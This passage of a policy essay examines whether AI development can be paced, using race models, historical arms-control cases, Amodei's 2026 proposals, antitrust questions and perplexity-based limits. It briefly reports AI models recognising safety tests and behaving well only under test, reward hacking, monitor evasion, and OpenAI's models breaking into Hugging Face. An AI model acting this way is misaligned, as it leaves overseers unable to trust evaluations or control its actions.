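| None (an arms race) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50 percent | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100 percent (a "suicide race") | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no chance of disaster, building is always better, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. If the chance is 50 percent, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, as in an assurance game.

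With these numbers, which Grace says she invented, a player whose rival holds back should still build unless the chance of disaster is above 45 percent. She reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which seems to weaken her argument. But her numbers make a disaster no worse than losing to the rival. If a disaster is instead ten times as bad as defeat, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. Much of the disagreement between Grace and Aschenbrenner is therefore about how bad losing to China would be compared with a disaster.

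In both versions, a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build unless the chance of disaster is above 90 percent. Grace replies that developers have more choices than building or not building. In another of her models, each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and its safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself. Even if the rival puts everything into speed, and an unsafe system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the other player can do best by putting everything into safety, because losing to a safer rival is better than winning with an unsafe system. Grace doesn't think these models are very good, but she uses them to show that the answer depends on details most people never check.

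She also complains that people give up on slowing AI without examining the idea. Researchers who had spent about 15 years trying to design a morally perfect superintelligence, she writes, dismissed the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Her criticism was fair in 2022, but it is less so now that the heads of several leading companies have called for a slower pace.

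### Whether holding back only changes the winner

The fourth premise is that rivals would keep the same pace if one developer slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this against estimates of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. That alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is about half that, and the think tank attributes most of the difference to distillation.

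If American companies held each new model back for another six months of testing, their lead over Chinese developers might hardly change, because Chinese developers learn from those models' answers and would get them six months later too. ChinaTalk is less optimistic about limits on computing power, which it expects would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are rough, and the relationship may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data rivals collect from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If such safeguards keep working, America's lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

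The premise also counts only against stopping alone, which few people propose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause, and the specific safety measures that campaigners ask for would shift the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

Cowen doesn't seem to expect a winner. In Stay Tuned's *The Long Game with Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer*, he said that America won't beat China, that China probably won't beat America, and that the open question is the terms of the stalemate. He was talking about the countries' whole rivalry, but if the same is true of AI, a country that slows down risks a worse position but not a final defeat.

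### Two races against rivals who were far behind

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. They were wrong about Germany. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) explains that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

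Allied investigators found papers in late 1944 showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had enough money, staff and momentum to continue without the rival that had justified it.

The Bulletin says the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Even if they hadn't, someone would eventually have built one. Physicists in several countries understood by 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, though stolen American secrets helped it do so sooner.

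Fear that a rival has a secret project can also be correct. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

Americans had less excuse for believing in the missile gap. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American experts believed it was far ahead. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) recalls that John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the gap. The United States actually had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. The US Army and Navy had disagreed with the alarming estimates, but the Bulletin reports that officials sidelined their objections and then kept the true figures secret for years.

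Satellite photographs, which the United States first obtained in August 1960, helped to correct the mistake. But the American build-up that had begun with it continued. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than the United States. The Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one and partly a response to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet leaders had backed down.

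### Restraint among scientists

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create new diseases. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the next year, and later relaxed them as evidence suggested the danger was smaller than the biologists had feared.

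The scientists gave up something valuable, because the first laboratory to succeed could expect prizes and, before long, a share of a new industry. But the full pause lasted only seven months. The NIH also paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money, and scientists who broke the rules would find it hard to publish. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet approved. The journal *Science* reported this within the year.

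Human reproductive cloning is an even clearer exception to the idea that somebody always builds what is possible. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned cloning people, although no binding global treaty forbids it. Nobody has shown that a cloned person has been born. Grace points out that countries have held back without formally coordinating, and that China imprisoned a scientist there who edited babies' genes.

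She thinks that cloning could have made countries more competitive, but the reward seems small. A clone of a brilliant scientist would start as a baby, need 20 years of education, and might choose a different career. Early attempts would also probably harm some of the children. Countries can give up a technology like that much more easily than one they expect to help them win a war.

Some of Grace's other examples show that restraint can do harm. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented. But the example supports Andreessen as well as Grace, because he argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, in a manifesto that Fortune (2023) reported on.

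### Limits on what rivals could see

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that the treaty left out underground tests because they could pass for earthquakes, while instruments could detect atmospheric tests from far away. The negotiators had discussed a complete ban but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

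The three countries kept to the treaty, partly because they gave up little by doing so. They continued to develop new warheads with underground tests. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced a similar bargain in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Americans were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and didn't want to give up that lead, and satellites couldn't show how many warheads a nose cone held. Both sides then added thousands of warheads while keeping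 to the limit on launchers.

The second SALT agreement, in 1979, dealt with the problem through a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The US Senate never approved the agreement, but both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986. The rule shows that negotiators can sometimes limit something hidden, such as the warheads inside a missile, by counting something visible, such as the missiles themselves.

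### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in apparently civilian institutes, where equipment for making vaccines could also grow anthrax.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

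The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. The convention had no inspections that could have exposed the Soviet programme or shown Soviet scientists that the American one had ended.

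### What seven cases can establish

The table compares the cases by the size of the reward, the number of actors and whether rivals could detect cheating. The judgements about reward are rough.

| Case | Reward for going ahead | Main actors | Could rivals see what others were doing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Very large | A few states | Hardly | America raced a rival that had chosen not to |
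| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Large | Two states | Not until satellites | America raced a rival that was behind |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Large for scientists | Dozens of laboratories | Usually, through publication | A short pause, then rules |
| Test ban, 1963 | Small, since underground tests continued | Three signatories, two outsiders | Yes | Signatories complied |
| SALT, from 1972 | Moderate | Two states | Launchers yes, warheads no | Launchers levelled off, warheads multiplied |
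| Human cloning, from 1997 | Small | Many laboratories | Not reliably | No confirmed births |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | Large in Soviet eyes | Several states | No | Secret violation for about two decades |

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, just as a few peaceful societies refute the claim that people always compete. They can't show how often restraint works. Writers pick famous cases, and a technology that nobody bothered to build rarely becomes famous, so some successful restraint goes uncounted. Secret violations have the opposite effect, because they make failed restraint look successful. If no Soviet scientist had defected, the biological weapons ban might be listed as a success, and some of today's apparent successes may be violations that nobody has discovered.

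The pattern in the table fits the idea that agreements last longer when rivals can see cheating, but seven cases are too few to prove it. Cloning doesn't fit well, since a clinic could probably hide an attempt, though the small reward and strong public disapproval may have made detection less important. None of the successful agreements made anyone give up the most valuable part of a technology for long, so they are better precedents for pacing AI than for banning it.

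### How AI compares

The reward for developing AI is much larger than the reward for cloning or for testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere. If Aschenbrenner is right about military power, it is closer to the reward for building the first atomic bomb, which was far larger than the reward in any case of successful restraint in the table. The comparison is less discouraging if people expect an AI system to escape its maker's control, because winning the race would then be worth much less.

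The number of actors is moderate. AI has more leading developers than SALT had parties, but most of them answer to one of two governments. Andreessen's claim that AI is everywhere applies better to using and copying models than to building the strongest ones. Aschenbrenner expects the largest future training systems to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, which would make them hard to hide.

Cheating is the hardest of the three to judge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Sinha points out that one where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. He therefore doubts Amodei's proposal for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which Amodei compares to Cold War limits on missiles. Outsiders could count chips and power stations, much as governments used satellites to count missile launchers, but they would need access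 to the developers' records and staff to see what the chips are doing.

Aschenbrenner adds that an agreement is stable only if a little cheating doesn't matter. The 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles, so 50 hidden ones would have added only 3 percent, but a secret AI project that gained seven months would erase America's average lead over China. This is a strong objection if a lead of months is decisive, but if Arbel and Tokson are right that followers soon catch up, a cheater would gain less and inspectors would have more time to notice.

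Algorithms could also keep improving under a limit on computing power, much as warheads multiplied under the cap on launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. He writes that a key algorithmic recipe could pass from one developer to another in an hour-long call, which satellites could not detect. A limit would probably still slow this progress, because developers need computing power to test new ideas.

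## Attempts by AI developers to agree on a slower pace

If developers race only because they expect their rivals to, they should be willing to slow down together if offered a way to do so. Developers and their employees have made several such offers since 2018, and the results suggest how far rivals will cooperate.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI, which still competes with Anthropic and Google, would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and a company that considers itself the most careful developer will rarely conclude that one does.

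In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk, who signed the letter, started his own AI company the same year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those problems in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

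### From a staff statement to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, later put the number of signatures above 1,300.

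The statement asks only for the option to slow down, so signing it required little of the companies. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing. He thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, it is useful for a developer to hear its rivals' chief scientists say publicly that they might want to hold back.

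OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month, and Amodei gives this as one of two reasons for the essay he published on 12 September. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
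- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because a developer has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if the rival can race in secret. In the Los Angeles Times's summary, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, the third would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and the hardest would be a full pause.

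Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use the time to study existing models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that his rivals Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. Hassabis liked the direction but said the details needed work, and none of the four named a speed that would be too fast.

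President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. According to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, he said "guardrails" were possible but wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that a day later he called the fears a hoax.

China's response wasn't encouraging either. President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and a global pact on governing it at a summit in New Delhi, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

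The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei is asking China to slow down while trying to widen America's lead through tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, counts three paragraphs about chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. Sinha uses Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

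### Promises that could break competition law

Amodei's second step may be illegal in the United States. If rival carmakers agreed to release new models less often, customers would wait longer for better cars, and the carmakers would probably lose in court. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement between AI developers could look much the same under the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of what the developers would need.

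Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption to address safety. They can both be right, because a company can delay its own training or let evaluators in without asking anyone, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will wait.

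On 18 September, six days after the essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

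Companies don't break the law by independently reaching the same decision, and public praise for an essay is thin evidence of a secret deal. But even a weak lawsuit could discourage the statements a slowdown depends on. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Rivals in an assurance game need to hear exactly this from one another, but a plaintiff's lawyer could see it as an offer to collude.

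The proposed antitrust waiver has found little support outside the largest companies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms, who fear it would strengthen the biggest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

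Guidance from regulators would probably be enough to let developers exchange test methods or incident reports. It would give less protection to an agreement to slow down, because a regulator that promises not to sue can't stop chatbot subscribers from suing.

### The charge that a slowdown would be a cartel

Many of the plan's opponents think its real purpose is to protect the leading companies. Rivals that each spend billions to keep up with each other could save money by slowing down together, without losing customers to one another. New rules might also keep smaller competitors out. A $10 million-a-year safety team is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but a company with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford it.

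The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this case and adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sinha answers by citing the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

But a cartel of leaders would be unlikely to want a limit on the most capable models, because it would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from extending their lead while smaller developers caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader has to wait for the follower to draw level. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, which is the opposite of what a company looking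 for protection would ask for.

This reply is more convincing for a limit on pace set by a government than for one that the companies negotiate among themselves, since they could choose whatever suited them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few labs in one country writing the rules under an antitrust waiver, and he seems to have little reason to trust them to consider Cohere's interests.

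According to David Sacks, the companies could prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only wanted to capture their regulator. He is right that a company would show its sincerity by slowing down alone, but a company that refuses may still sincerely want a common rule.

Critics have also questioned whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. The contract is the more serious problem because the company under inspection pays the inspector, as the factories did in Gujarat, and Accenture could lose a lot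 of money if it displeases Anthropic.

Even an honest evaluator may not be able to stop a release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them proved little. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### A law in place of an agreement

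In November Amodei asked Congress to slow down the whole industry. In his second essay, he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't have to make agreements with one another. It would also bind developers who don't want to cooperate.

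*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer with a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a successor.

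That wait is the closest any of the proposals comes to a number. If a developer would otherwise use each new model immediately to help build the next, a 60-day wait would delay it by about six months over three generations, and a 90-day wait by about nine. The longer wait could eliminate America's seven-month average lead over China if Chinese developers kept their pace. America would probably lose less of its lead than that, since its researchers could keep working with their older models and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

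Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make the technology safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. This is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on what China does.

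### Measuring capability

To agree on a common limit, developers also need a common measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that do come next, the lower its perplexity.

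Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small steps brought abilities nobody had predicted. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

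Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring their models. That milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects perplexity to stay useful for longer than ordinary tests, which soon become too easy for models. Perplexity would also show progress regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

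He admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. It also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI calculated its scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. If OpenAI shared the code, rivals could train on it and score better without having a better model.

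Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He mainly objected that developers can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its loss at all. The table shows his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

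| Model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. OpenAI's own graph has the same problem over a longer period. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

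Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would make development more dangerous. Developers who reached it would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining scored better on automated tests of alignment, though Kaplan cautions that they are also better at detecting when someone is testing them.

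He would combine benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also add embedded auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because each added measure gives rivals more to dispute.

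The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan accepts that loss is informative. Counting computing power, the obvious alternative, also has serious problems. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold at which California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier. Perplexity at least reflects the better algorithms that let developers build more capable models with less computing power.

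On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI points out that the two don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

### What governments have agreed to

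Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. "Super intelligence" is now his administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

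This is more than Trump seemed willing to accept in mid-September, and it gives some official backing to Amodei's first step. But it does not limit speed, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can. Altman hopes discussing perplexity will help the companies agree on the standards they promised under the Accord.

The United States and China have made less progress. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control.

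Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, it is close to the bottom of Amodei's ladder. An incident channel could help keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either country how fast the other was moving.

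### Conduct by December 2026

Anthropic has done the most to slow itself down. It is delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work. Constantin reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

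Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October, in the filing for its share sale, before presenting it as a safety measure in November. But the filing makes the delay more credible, since companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before the *MisAnthropic Statement* criticised it for racing.

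Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 in early November. Anthropic waits 14 days between training a model and using it to improve the next, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose on everyone. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could eventually provide that information, and Anthropic has begun working with some. thezvi says that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

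Google seems less inclined to slow down. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, one of the two dangers that had prompted the plan Hassabis endorsed.

These delays are evidence against the claim that no company will slow down while its rivals keep going. But they lasted weeks, and each company could end its own delay at any time. By early December no developer had accepted a speed limit that anyone else could enforce, Congress had not passed one, and the United States and China had not begun to negotiate one.
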